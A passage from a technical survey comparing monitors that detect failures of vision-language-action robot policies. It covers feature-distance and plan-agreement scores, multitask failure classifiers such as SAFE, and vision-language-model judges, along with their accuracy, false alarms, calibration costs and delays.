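VLA-FAIL also computes a Mahalanobis distance from the features just before the network's final layer. It computes one distance for each movement in the chunk, using 1,024 features each time, and keeps the largest. Because the policy starts each plan from random noise, these features vary even when the camera image doesn't, so the monitor computes them from the same noise every time. Fixing the noise mattered more than the choice of distance. On π0.5, random network distillation had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.73 with fixed noise, close to the Mahalanobis distance's 0.72, but only 0.49 with changing noise.

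Plan agreement works well when a robot in an unfamiliar situation makes fast, jerky movements, as happened in the block-stacking and toy-kitchen tasks. It is weaker when the robot keeps retrying the same movement, probably because each plan then agrees with the last. The feature distance tends to catch more of those failures, and more of the cases where the robot falls back on a stock movement that doesn't suit the scene. It also usually raises the alarm earlier, because it needs no smoothing.

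VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score is too high. The table gives some of its results on real robots, with alarm levels set from 20 successful runs per task. X-VLA is a smaller VLA that the team also tested.

| Task and policy | Failures caught by plan agreement | Failures caught by feature distance | Failures caught by either | False alarms from either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks, π0.5 | 82% | 3% | 82% | 14% |
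| Toy kitchen, π0.5 | 89% | 1% | 89% | 12% |
| Filling a drawer, X-VLA | 40% | 96% | 96% | 7% |
| Filling a drawer, π0.5 | 50% | 61% | 69% | 33% |
| Stacking T-shapes, π0.5 | 35% | 53% | 66% | 0% |
| Loading a toy mixer, π0.5 | 17% | 24% | 33% | 0% |

Feature distance alone would have missed almost every failure in the first two rows, and plan agreement alone would have missed most of those in the third. The best argument for using both scores is that a builder can't easily predict which kind of failure a new task will produce. The two scores together still missed two-thirds of the failures on the mixer task with π0.5.

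The pair does worse than plan agreement alone on some measures. Averaged over all six tasks and both policies, the area under the precision-recall curve was about 0.86 for the pair and 0.89 for plan agreement. The pair also combines false alarms from both methods. On the drawer task with π0.5, it flagged 33% of successes, compared with 25% for plan agreement and 12% for the feature distance.

FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its scores signal a failure. Each score alone flagged about half of the successful runs, so requiring both removed many false alarms. VLA-FAIL sets its alarm levels so high that a single score often misses failures, so it catches more by raising an alarm when either score signals one. Römer and colleagues suggest that accepting either score may suit robots whose failures could hurt people. They favour a monitor that raises alarms less readily in a warehouse, where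 a misplaced parcel is rarely dangerous and a person has to check every false alarm.

VLA-FAIL adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step. Each new task requires the demonstrations used to fine-tune the policy (100 per task in these tests), about an hour of computing to extract their features, and 20 successful runs to set the alarm levels. The demonstrations already exist if the policy needed fine-tuning anyway, but there are none for a generalist policy that works without it.

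Calibration also requires many runs. NVIDIA tested GR00T 2 on 50 new tasks, and collecting 20 successful runs of each would mean 1,000 in total. At the model's 40% success rate without demonstrations, that would take about 2,500 attempts, and someone would have to judge whether each one succeeded.

### False alarms on new tasks and missed mistakes on familiar ones

If a builder skips this work and uses an old monitor on a new task, the monitor may raise alarms while the robot is working competently. Two signs of this are a jump in alarms on successful runs just after the robot switches to the new task, and alarms at the very start of a run. The cluster-distance score that Römer and colleagues tested flagged every successful run of the chair-pushing task. In the failed runs, it raised an alarm almost immediately, when the robot had hardly moved, so the scene probably triggered the alarm rather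 than a mistake by the robot.

Raising the alarm level would reduce alarms on the new task, but if all tasks share one level, the monitor would also miss more failures on the old ones. Limits on error rates may not hold on new tasks either. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) compared its own monitor with several others on unseen tasks. The others kept both misses and false alarms within the intended limits in at most 21% of runs. *SAFE* compares Mahalanobis distance and similar scores with detectors that learn from failures across many tasks.

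A monitor can also make the opposite error, raising no alarm when a robot smoothly does the wrong thing in familiar surroundings. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that stops smoothly or ignores its instruction. In their mixer task, for example, a robot told to load the yellow cup might load the lilac one without hesitating. The demonstrations include both cups, so the features may look normal, and the robot's successive plans agree with one another. Lowering the alarm threshold wouldn't help much, because such a run scores about the same as a good one.

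This problem is hard to notice because a monitor that misses these mistakes raises no alarms, just like one watching a reliable robot. Someone has to check the results of runs that raised no alarm, and a small sample may not be enough. If 5% of those runs ended with the wrong cup in the mixer, a person who checked 20 of them would have a 36% chance of finding no mistakes. Checking 60 would reduce that chance to about 5%.

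## Training one robot monitor on failures from many tasks

The monitors in the last section learn from successful runs, so a new task can trigger a false alarm even when the robot does it well. A builder can instead record both failures and successes on several tasks and train a single network to tell them apart. If a robot failing to stack blocks has something in common with one failing to close a drawer, the network might also recognise failures on tasks outside its training data. *SAFE* introduced this approach for VLAs, and developers of later multitask monitors usually compare their results with it.

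### Failures inside the policy's network

Each time the VLA policy plans, SAFE copies the internal features from the network's last layer, just before the policy converts them into movements, and combines them into one vector, e<sub>t</sub>.

*SAFE* tested whether these features carry information about failure by running the VLA π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long household tasks in simulation. The paper plotted the features in two dimensions, with similar vectors close together. Features from failing runs gathered in one region, which *SAFE* calls the "failure zone", whatever the task. In one run, the robot began normally and its features stayed outside the zone, then moved into it when the robot dropped a pot halfway through.

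The zone may reflect one common way this policy fails rather than failure in general. When π0-FAST failed on LIBERO-10, its movements usually became unstable and the arm moved to odd positions outside the camera's view, which would look much the same in any task. The older policy OpenVLA more often froze or trembled, and its failures formed many small clusters. On a real robot, the map for π0-FAST showed no clear separation between failures and successes. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) tries to identify what such signals represent by splitting them into simpler features and using a vision-language model to describe what the robot was doing when each feature appeared.

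### Two ways to compute the score

SAFE's first version, SAFE-MLP, passes each vector through a small network g. The sigmoid function σ turns the output into a number between 0 and 1, and the monitor adds up these numbers as the run goes on:

s<sub>t</sub> = σ(g(e<sub>1</sub>)) + σ(g(e<sub>2</sub>)) + … + σ(g(e<sub>t</sub>))

If the first six steps of a run score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, their total is 3.0. A run that scores 0.1 at every step totals only 0.6 after six steps, but it also reaches 3.0 after 30. SAFE therefore uses an alarm level that changes over the run.

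The second version, SAFE-LSTM, uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information forward from one step to the next:

s<sub>t</sub> = σ(LSTM(e<sub>1</sub>, …, e<sub>t</sub>))

This score always lies between 0 and 1, and it can fall again if the robot recovers. The total in SAFE-MLP can only rise.

Both versions learn from one label per run, success or failure, so nobody has to watch the recordings and mark the moment of failure. Training pushes the output towards 1 at every step of a failed run, including the steps before anything went wrong, and towards 0 at every step of a successful run. The networks have only one or two layers, which limits how much they can memorise about the training tasks, and they usually train in under a minute.

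### The held-out-task test in simulation

To test SAFE on unseen tasks, its developers picked three of the ten LIBERO tasks at random and kept them out of training. They had 50 runs of each task and trained on 60% of the runs from the other seven, or 210 runs. They repeated this with three different random splits for each of the policies OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. They also used SimplerEnv, which simulates two real robots, and held out one of the four tasks for each robot.

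In the LIBERO test, the simulator stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds but lets a failed run continue until time is up. A detector could therefore separate successes from failures perfectly using run length alone. To prevent this, the developers compared all runs of a task at the length of that task's shortest run.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve from *SAFE*, averaged over the three policies on LIBERO-10 and a version of π0 on SimplerEnv.

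| Score | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 0.814 | 0.780 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.823 | 0.770 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours (cosine) | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| LogpZO | 0.797 | 0.710 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.803 | 0.675 |
| Random network distillation | 0.746 | 0.660 |

SAFE was barely better than the best distance scores on seen tasks, but it had a clearer advantage on unseen ones. The developers also gave the older distance methods examples of failures, which made the comparison fairer. Each distance score was the distance from past successes minus the distance from past failures, so a monitor fitted only to successes might have done worse.

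But SAFE-MLP's lead over Mahalanobis distance on unseen tasks varies widely between settings. The lead averages 0.105, and about three-quarters of that comes from SimplerEnv, where the result depends on a single held-out task per robot. Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.53 there, with a standard deviation of 0.32 across the splits. With π0 and π0-FAST on LIBERO, Mahalanobis distance did slightly better than SAFE-MLP.

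Methods that sample several plans also beat SAFE in two settings. With π0-FAST on LIBERO's unseen tasks, Agia's plan-consistency score reached 0.853 using ten samples per step, compared with 0.845 for the better version of SAFE. With π0, the variation in gripper commands across ten samples scored 0.752, compared with 0.733 for SAFE. These leads are small, and producing ten plans instead of one made π0 take 1.52 times as long and π0-FAST 2.21 times as long. SAFE adds less than a millisecond, because the policy has already computed the features it uses.

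### Thirteen tasks on a real arm

The hardest test in *SAFE* used a Franka arm controlled by π0-FAST on 13 tasks, such as closing a door, putting a marker in a cup and unfolding a cloth. *SAFE* recorded 30 successes and 30 failures of each task, 780 runs in all, and held out three tasks in each of five random splits.

SAFE-MLP's area under the curve was 0.87 on seen tasks but only 0.64 on unseen ones, where chance would give 0.5. It still did better than the alternatives on unseen tasks, where the best distance score reached 0.60, LogpZO 0.52 and random network distillation 0.46.

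The developers suggest that these tasks were more varied than the simulated ones, so their failures had less in common. That would explain why the map of features showed no failure zone. It also suggests that the good results in simulation depended partly on policies that failed in similar ways on every task.

### How overfitting to seen tasks shows

A drop from 0.87 to 0.64 is a sign of overfitting, meaning the network has learned things about the training tasks that don't apply elsewhere. In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained SAFE themselves on four combinations of policy and simulator, using 50 runs per task, and judged the scores from the first quarter of each run. They found a smaller drop, with SAFE-MLP averaging 0.77 on seen tasks and 0.65 on unseen ones.

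They blame the features, which mix what the scene looks like with what the robot is doing. A network trained on them might learn to associate a certain stove and pot with failure, which wouldn't help in a task without a stove. Instead of using the features, their monitor, ActProbe, measures plan agreement at each step, much as Seligmann and colleagues do, and the size of the planned movements. A small LSTM estimates the probability of failure from these two measurements, along with the time elapsed and a description of the task. ActProbe averaged 0.76 on seen tasks, about the same as SAFE-MLP, and fell only slightly, to 0.74, on unseen ones.

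The task description matters because the same movements can be normal in one task and a warning sign in another. On tasks that involve opening doors and drawers, ActProbe scored 0.83 with the right description but 0.49, no better than chance, with a description from a different kind of task.

Some of a monitor's success on seen tasks may come from recognising the task without judging the run. The policy's success rate ranged from 40% to 80% across SimplerEnv's four tasks for Google's robot. A detector that only identified the task and gave every run that task's usual failure rate as its score would have an area under the curve of about 0.69 across all four tasks together. It would have no failure rate to use on a new task. This shortcut can't explain the result on the Franka arm, where every task had equal numbers of failures and successes. A builder can check for the shortcut by calculating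 the area separately for each task.

### Finding the moments that matter

SAFE's labels may be another cause of overfitting. Each run gets a single label, so if a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, SAFE's training treats the good grasp as part of the failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the single label but trains an LSTM to find the moments that indicate failure.

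Their training compares pairs of runs, one failed and one successful. It takes the highest score in each and penalises the network unless the failed run's peak is higher by a set margin m:

penalty = max(0, m − peak of failed run + peak of successful run)

With a margin of 1, peaks of 0.9 and 0.3 give a penalty of 0.4. The carrot run needs only one high-scoring moment to satisfy this rule, so the network can give the good grasp a low score. A second penalty works within each failed run. It finds the point where the score rises most sharply, treats that as the start of the failure, and pushes the average score after it above the average before it. This penalty starts only after 50 rounds of training, because the sharpest rise isn't a reliable sign of when the failure began until the network has learned something about failure.

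The estimated starting points were close to those GPT-5.2 marked from the videos. With OpenVLA, the estimates fell on average 42% of the way through the run, and GPT-5.2's marks fell at 40%. Four researchers checked GPT-5.2's marks on 76 failed runs and agreed with 91% of them.

Park and colleagues compared their monitor with SAFE-MLP on four sets of tasks, using two different policies on LIBERO-10. The table gives balanced accuracy.

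| Tasks and policy | SAFE-MLP, seen | SAFE-MLP, unseen | Hide-and-Seek, seen | Hide-and-Seek, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, OpenVLA | 82% | 78% | 85% | 83% |
| LIBERO-10, π0 | 87% | 80% | 89% | 89% |
| VLABench (simulated), π0.5 | 79% | 64% | 86% | 71% |
| Real robot with cubes, π0.5 | 99% | 80% | 97% | 91% |
| Real robot in a toy kitchen, π0.5 | 78% | 88% | 97% | 97% |

Hide-and-Seek did better on unseen tasks in every row. The clearest evidence that the labels were responsible is a separate test. When Park and colleagues applied the run's label to every step but kept the rest of their method, balanced accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points with both OpenVLA and π0. Better use of labels doesn't always narrow the gap between seen and unseen tasks, though. On VLABench, Hide-and-Seek scored about 7 points higher than SAFE-MLP on both kinds of task, so the gap stayed at 14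 or 15 points.

The real-robot results look excellent, but the four cube tasks were very similar: putting a yellow cube in a container, putting a green cube in it, putting a blue and a green cube in it, and stacking a red cube on a blue one. Each split used three tasks for training and the fourth for testing. A monitor trained on fumbles with a yellow cube would count as generalising to an unseen task if it detected the same fumble with a green one.

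A builder can also train a monitor on only the steps leading up to each failure, if people mark when the failure began. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* does this with VLA-TuG, a monitor trained and tested on 228 simulated tasks and 8 real ones. Its training discards everything after the mistake, on the theory that those steps teach the network to recognize runs that have already failed rather than runs about to fail. On unseen tasks, VLA-TuG improved on the best other trained monitor by up to 30% on the paper's measure of early detection. It also predicts which of ten kinds of failure is coming, such as a bad grasp. The method required a dataset of 3,180 annotated runs.

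### How many failures a builder must collect

A few dozen failures can be enough to train a monitor when the tasks are alike. Judging by the success rates in *SAFE*, its 210 training runs on LIBERO included about 97 failures by OpenVLA but only about 31 by π0. For each group of tasks, Park and colleagues trained on 72 real runs, fewer than 30 of which were failures. The Franka experiment had far more failures, 300 from the ten seen tasks in each split, but still produced the weakest results on unseen tasks. So the variety of tasks probably matters at least as much as the number of failures.

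Failures take longer to collect as policies improve. If a policy succeeds 40% of the time, a builder needs about 50 attempts to collect 30 failures on a task. At 95%, the builder needs about 600 attempts, or 6,000 to collect 30 failures on each of ten tasks. SAFE left one SimplerEnv task out of its tests because the policy succeeded 98% of the time. Staging failures by moving objects or blocking the arm would be quicker, but the monitor might learn to recognise the staging.

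A multitask monitor can still need less data if the robot has many tasks. Suppose a task-specific monitor needs 20 successful runs of each task to set its alarm level. The 600 runs from SAFE's ten seen tasks on the Franka arm would then be enough to set alarm levels for 30 tasks. With more than 30 tasks, the multitask monitor would need less data, as long as its lower accuracy on new tasks is acceptable.

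### Learning from recordings without labels

Robot developers usually have many hours of recordings that nobody has labelled for monitoring. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) first trains a vision-language model on 25 hours of such recordings, covering 12 tasks and two kinds of robot, before introducing any labels. The model learns to predict features of later camera images from the robot's commands, to work out the commands from changes in the images, and to fill in hidden parts of an image.

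The team then used 52 or 100 labelled runs from four tasks to train the model to report which phase of the task the robot was in, whether the robot was failing and whether the task was complete. The finished monitor needs only the camera images and the instruction, so it also works with a policy whose internal features are inaccessible.

RoboMonitor needed fewer labelled runs than Robometer to identify phases, but not to detect failures. With 52 labelled runs, it identified the phase correctly 93.1% of the time. Robometer, a model trained on videos of robots succeeding and failing, reached 91.7% after the same kind of training on 100 runs. For failures, Ajith and colleagues measured average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve. With 52 runs, RoboMonitor scored 0.46 and Robometer 0.59. With 100 runs, RoboMonitor scored higher, at 0.72 against 0.68. One likely reason is that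 recordings made to train policies contain few failures, so a model can learn how a task normally unfolds from them but not much about how it goes wrong. The labels also took more work than SAFE's, because they described each moment of a run and not just its outcome.

In live trials, RoboMonitor caught 15 of 18 failures while a real two-armed robot packed reels, and 11 of 12 while a simulated one sorted tools. It raised no false alarms in 80 trials. These are good results for a factory with a fixed list of jobs. They don't show how the monitor would handle a new task, because all four test tasks were in its labelled training data.

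### Reading progress from the policy

Researchers can also build a multitask monitor without collecting any failures. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) train a monitor to estimate how much of a task remains. They label each moment of a successful demonstration with the fraction of its time remaining, which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. A computer can assign these labels automatically. They then fit a linear probe, which estimates this fraction by multiplying each of π0.5's internal features by a learned weight and adding up the results.

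While the robot works, the monitor compares the estimate with what a typical run would have left:

s<sub>t</sub> = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ)

Here μ is the average length of a successful run. If μ is 40 seconds, half the task should remain after 20 seconds. If the robot has dropped a spoon and its features still resemble those early in the task, the probe might estimate that 0.8 of the task remains, giving a score of 0.3. If nothing has changed after 30 seconds, the score rises to 0.55. A robot that freezes therefore gets a steadily rising score, even if every camera image looks familiar.

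Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on six VLABench tasks, using all 20 ways of holding out three of them. On the unseen tasks, Progress Probes told failed runs from successful ones with an area under the curve of 0.900, compared with 0.896 for SAFE-MLP, which had also trained on failures. SAFE-MLP was better at telling whether the robot was failing at a given moment, scoring 0.866 against 0.794. On six real tasks with a Franka arm, again with three held out, Progress Probes did better on this moment-by-moment test, scoring 0.81 against 0.60.

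Elapsed time may account for part of these results. The score rises with every second, so if failed runs last longer than successful ones, as they do on LIBERO, a plain timer would also tell many of them apart. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't compare their monitor with a timer. The real-world test was also small, with 20 runs per task. On pouring coffee beans, the probe scored 0.26 when its training included the task and 0.84 when it did not. Seeing a task in training shouldn't make a monitor that much worse at it, so the scores for individual tasks are probably unreliable.

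A progress score can also miss some failures. A robot may appear to be on schedule when it puts the wrong cup in the mixer at a normal pace, or when its arm completes the pouring motion but the beans miss the bowl. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the policy's features may hardly change in such cases.

### How new the unseen tasks were

In most of these experiments, the held-out task was new to the monitor but not to the policy. The policies tested on LIBERO had already trained on LIBERO data. Park and colleagues trained π0.5 on 25 demonstrations of each real task, including the one held out from the monitor, and Bhardwaj and colleagues used 60. The held-out tasks also used the same robot and camera arrangement as the monitor's training tasks, and usually the same objects. These tests show that a monitor can cover a new task when the policy has already trained on it, but they are much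 weaker evidence about a generalist policy attempting a task for the first time.

SAFE's experiment on the Franka arm came closer to that situation. The policy controlling the arm had trained on a large general dataset, and the developers added no demonstrations of the experiment's 13 tasks. This was also the test in which SAFE-MLP's score fell to 0.64 and every other method scored lower.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) changed the conditions further by training SAFE on ordinary runs and testing it on real runs with clutter, different lighting, unfamiliar objects and some new tasks. Averaged over nine alarm settings, its F1 score was 0.41 with π0 and 0.75 with π0-FAST. Flagging every run would have scored 0.73 and 0.77. F1 is high for a monitor that flags everything when most runs fail, as they did here, and some of the nine settings were strict enough to miss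 many failures. Even so, SAFE did much worse than a builder would have expected from its results in simulation.

To address this, they deliberately varied the conditions before deployment by adding distracting objects to the scene and rewording the instructions. They ran the policy again under these conditions and used the runs both to train the monitor and to set its alarm level. The F1 score rose to 0.81 with π0-FAST and 0.54 with π0, though the π0 score was still lower than flagging every run would have achieved.

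## Asking a vision-language model to judge the robot

Most of the monitors so far look for signs of failure in a policy's features or plans. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can judge the robot from the outside. The monitor sends the model the robot's instruction, recent camera images, and a question about whether the robot is making progress or is about to cause harm. Because the task is given as ordinary text, the same monitor can in principle judge both shirt-folding and plant-watering. Researchers call such a judge "zero-shot" if nobody has trained it on robot failures or shown it examples of the task.

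### Sentinel's fast and slow checks

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sentinel, an early monitor of this kind. Sentinel pairs a vision-language model with a faster statistical check, and either can raise the alarm. Agia restates the work in the 2026 thesis.

The fast check is called STAC, for "statistical measures of temporal action consistency". Like VLA-FAIL, it compares the overlapping parts of successive action chunks, but it compares whole sets of sampled plans. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, two single plans may differ widely although nothing is wrong. One of STAC's distance measures handles this as follows:

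D = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

Here k is close to 1 for two similar plans and close to 0 for two very different ones. If half the old plans go left and half go right, and the new plans split the same way, each average is about 0.5 and D is 0. If every old plan goes left and every new one goes right, D is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. STAC adds up these distances over the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the level that 95% of past successful runs stayed below.

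The slow check sends a video, at about one image per second, to a model such as GPT-4o. The prompt describes the task and gives the time elapsed and the time limit. The model writes questions about how the robot and the objects have moved, answers them, assesses progress and ends with "ok" or "failure". Sentinel ran this check twice per run. The video is essential because GPT-4o, when given only a single image, flagged every successful run of a box-closing task.

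STAC misses failures in which the robot's successive plans agree, such as stalling, drifting away or putting an object in the wrong place. The vision-language model can recognise those failures, but erratic movements are harder to see in a slow video. The table shows results for a simulated robot closing a box, where most failures were erratic, and a real robot pushing a chair under a table.

| Detector | Box: failures caught | Box: false alarms | Chair: failures caught | Chair: false alarms |
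|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 99% | 6% | 80% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 9% | 90% | 0% |
| Both (Sentinel) | 100% | 13% | 100% | 10% |

STAC appeared to need little help in the box tests. But in simulated tests where robots mostly failed by making no progress, it caught only 44% of failures, while the combination caught 93%. The chair test had only ten failures and ten successes, and the number of failures caught by STAC and GPT-4o differed by just one.

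Sentinel used plain instructions but still required task-specific preparation. STAC needed successful runs of each task to set its alarm level. The prompts were also much more detailed than a user's request. The one for the box specified which lids to fold and that the robots should not grasp them. For the task of covering a box with a blanket, the team took a majority vote over three prompts, two of which included a video or final images from successful runs.

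### Training a judge on failures

General models' training data contains few robot failures, so several teams have trained them further on examples. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ARMOR, a seven-billion-parameter model. It is trained on many recordings labelled only "success" or "failure" and a smaller number with written explanations. ARMOR produces a verdict and an explanation, then uses both as input to revise them over several rounds. It runs this process several times in parallel and keeps the answer with the least uncertainty.

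ARMOR was right 92% and 99% of the time on two sets of simulated tasks, and about 73% of the time on two sets of warehouse recordings. Claude 3.7, given three worked examples, scored 56% and 63% on the simulated tasks and 65% on both warehouse sets. The revision mainly improved the explanations. On one simulated set, a version without it reached 90%, compared with 92% for the full system. These figures are weak evidence of how ARMOR would perform in unfamiliar settings, because even in the two tests that took their simple labels from another environment, it trained on explained examples from the test environment.

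In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to check a plan before the robot starts and to compare images from before and after each step. They made about 31,000 training examples automatically from successful runs. In simulation, they changed the robot's movements so that, for instance, the gripper never closed. For real recordings, they kept the images and changed the instruction, or replaced the final image with the first one to show no progress.

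On three real-world benchmarks outside its training data, Guardian correctly judged 86%, 77% and 85% of completed steps, compared with 80%, 77% and 79% for GPT-4o. Pacaud and colleagues also tried Sentinel's self-questioning prompt with GPT-4o on these steps. It did not improve accuracy on any of the three benchmarks and lowered it on one from 79% to 66%.

They then let Guardian trigger up to three retries on a real robot doing three new tasks. In normal conditions, the robot succeeded in 34 of 60 attempts without a judge and 44 with Guardian. When people moved or swapped objects during the task, successes rose from 9 to 38 out of 60 with Guardian. A poor judge can make a working robot worse. Without failure training, the same model helped with the disturbances but reduced successes in normal conditions from 34 to 28.

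### Trained judges in unfamiliar laboratories

The case for training looks weaker on more varied recordings. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 finished attempts from 14 public sources. All five judges trained to detect robot failures scored below the general models they started from, though two of the gaps were tiny. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) ran a similar comparison with a newer judge, trained on 52,598 recordings.

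The table gives balanced accuracy. The last column shows the best-scoring general model from a major developer in each test.

| Test | Trained judge | Same model before failure training | Best general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FailBench, 13 sources | Guardian, 63% | 63% | Gemini 3 Flash, 77% |
| FailBench without Guardian's two home sources | Guardian, 60% | 64% | Not reported |
| Familiar robot, new runs | RoboJev, 95% | 88% | GPT-6 Astra, 93% |
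| Familiar robot, two new tasks | RoboJev, 93% | 91% | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, 96% |
| Unfamiliar laboratories and robots | RoboJev, 78% | 79% | GPT-6.1 Sol, 79% |

RoboJev's training helped most with new runs on a robot included in that training, but the benefit disappeared in unfamiliar laboratories. The comparison with its starting model is fair because both received the same images. The GPT models, however, received only four images per attempt, while RoboJev received ten and, where available, final images from other cameras.

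The format of the recordings may explain part of Guardian's drop. Guardian learned to compare images taken before and after a short step, but many FailBench sources show a whole attempt on video. On 30 complete RoboFail episodes, all failures, it caught only 30%, although Pacaud and colleagues had measured 86% accuracy on single RoboFail steps. Its training examples may also be too narrow. Changing the instruction "put the carrot in the bowl" to "put the carrot in the pan" teaches a model to match objects with words, but not to notice a slipping grasp.

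Some scores were misleading when they were published. The trained judge RoboFAC reportedly reached 80.6% accuracy on a test in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. On a balanced set of 60 attempts, it identified all 30 failures but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. *I-FailSense* (2025) reports that a judge trained on mismatched instructions generalises to other kinds of error without further training, but the version tested in FailBench scored 50%, the same as guessing.

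### Hazards in tasks that succeed

A judge that checks only whether the task succeeded would approve a robot that waters a plant while water runs onto a power strip below. In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) train a separate judge to detect such risks. EMBGuard takes an image of the scene and a proposed action in words, such as "water the plant", then decides whether the action is risky, names one of seven types of risk and describes the hazard.

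The training data contain 15,100 pairs, each matching a computer-generated image with an action. They include the same scene with a safe action, such as moving the power strip, and the same action without the hazard, so a model can't do well just by treating every power strip as dangerous.

Judging risk from images remains hard for vision-language models. On 329 real photographs, the larger version of EMBGuard correctly judged whether a risk was present 54% of the time, up from 47% before training. GPT-5.1 scored 56% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%. On a smaller, balanced sample, people scored 86% and EMBGuard 51%. Training helped more on generated images, where EMBGuard's accuracy rose from 58% to 71%.

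Most of the large models' errors were false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 83% of the safe scenarios. In simulated household tasks it caught 88% of the risky steps, but only 22% of its alarms were correct, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would keep stopping unnecessarily. EMBGuard's main practical advantage is that it raised fewer false alarms.

EMBGuard can't directly monitor a VLA, because a VLA outputs movements and EMBGuard needs a description of the action. It also misses anything the camera doesn't show, such as a lit stove behind the robot.

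### Better models and better judges

The main argument for these judges is that a builder can swap in a better model whenever one comes out, without collecting new failure examples. FailBench gives this some support. Qwen3-VL scored 53% with two billion parameters, 65% with four billion and 69% with eight billion. GPT-4o scored 69%, eight points below the newer Gemini 3 Flash.

But a newer model isn't always a better judge. *RoboReward* (2026) ranks models by their error in scoring a robot's progress. GPT-5 had an error of 0.81, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did worse, at 0.90 and 0.89. The small GPT-5 mini had the lowest error of the four, at 0.69. In Chen's tests on unfamiliar laboratories, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 74% and 79%. Four images may have been too few to show what these models can do, but a builder can't assume that a newer model will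 fix the monitor.

### Contact and fine geometry

General models judge best when the outcome is clear from which objects moved and where. They do much worse when success depends on whether two parts touch. On FailBench's recordings of precise assembly, no judge scored above 60%, although the same judges scored up to 95% on recordings from another source.

Navasardyan and colleagues read a sample of the reasoning that Gemma 4, an open model, generated before its wrong answers. The reasoning often described the outcome as uncertain and then treated it as a success. In one case, it left open whether a toy was in a drawer or only at its edge, but the model still labeled the attempt a success. In another, grapes seemed to be in the gripper from one camera but were plainly on the table in two other views, and the model's answer matched the first view. More reasoning didn't seem to help, since the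 model's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones.

Cropping the video to the area that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's average from 77% to 80%. On precise assembly, its score rose only from 57% to 59%. Some of the missing evidence probably isn't in the images. The motor factory needed a load cell to detect a stuck cable, and FailBench's judges received no force or sound recordings, although four of the benchmark's sources include them.

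### Delay and cost per check

The published times come from different hardware and different amounts of video, so they give only a rough idea of speed.

| Judge | Time per check | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in Sentinel | 14.0 seconds | Cloud service |
| ARMOR | 8 to 11 seconds | Eight A100 processors |
| Guardian | 0.68 seconds, or 4.3 with written reasoning | One H100 processor |
| EMBGuard | 0.54 or 0.72 seconds, depending on size | One RTX 6000 Ada processor |
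| RoboJev | 0.26 seconds | One H100 processor |

A judge that takes 14 seconds can't stop a collision, because π0.7 would make roughly 28 to 47 new plans in that time. Agia and colleagues used such a judge only for failures that could wait. RoboJev, EMBGuard and Guardian without written reasoning are fast enough to check a robot about once a second, but RoboJev's accuracy was measured on finished attempts. Chen tells users that a low average error is not enough reason to treat RoboJev as a safety monitor.

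Chen estimates RoboJev's computing cost at $0.19 per 1,000 checks, excluding video processing and idle time. At that rate, checking once a second for eight hours would cost about $5.50. Renting a processor for only one robot over the same eight hours would cost about $21.50, because the processor would sit idle most of the time.

Frequent checks also give a judge more chances to be wrong. *PLanAR* (2026), a study of robots that use vision-language models to plan and check their work, illustrates this with a judge that is right 90% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance of six correct checks in a row is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

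### Errors shared with the policy

Developers usually build VLAs on top of vision-language models, so the policy and its judge may have learned to see from similar data. A policy might take a lilac cup after mistaking it for the yellow one. If the judge misreads colours in 10% of cases, independently of the policy, it will miss one in ten of these failures. If it has the same overall accuracy but misreads exactly the same cups as the policy, it will miss all of them.

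FailBench allows a partial test because it reports how much the judges' errors overlap. Its figures imply that the four-billion-parameter Qwen model was wrong on about 61% of the attempts that the eight-billion-parameter one got wrong, compared with 35% of all attempts. GPT-4o was wrong on about 53% of the attempts that Gemma 4 got wrong, compared with 33% of all attempts. Related models therefore seem to share more errors, but models from different companies also share many, perhaps because some recordings are hard for any model. A majority vote of the three best judges was only about two points better than the best judge alone.

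These overlaps are between judges, and a policy may make different errors. A direct test would run policies built on two different models, have judges built on each model score both, and check whether each judge misses more failures by the policy that shares its model. The closest evidence comes from *MotorMind* (2026), in which one unmodified vision-language model both directs the robot and checks the result. Its remaining failures came mostly from misjudging what was where in the image and from declaring tasks complete too early. Shared errors would produce this pattern, but so could a weak judge built on any model.

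## Setting alarm thresholds and raising alarms in time

Some judges answer "ok" or "failure" directly, but most monitors produce a number, and someone has to choose the level at which the robot stops. If the level is too low, the robot keeps stopping when nothing is wrong, and if it is too high, the alarm comes too late to prevent damage or never comes. Most developers of robot monitors set the level with conformal prediction.

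### From successful runs to an alarm level

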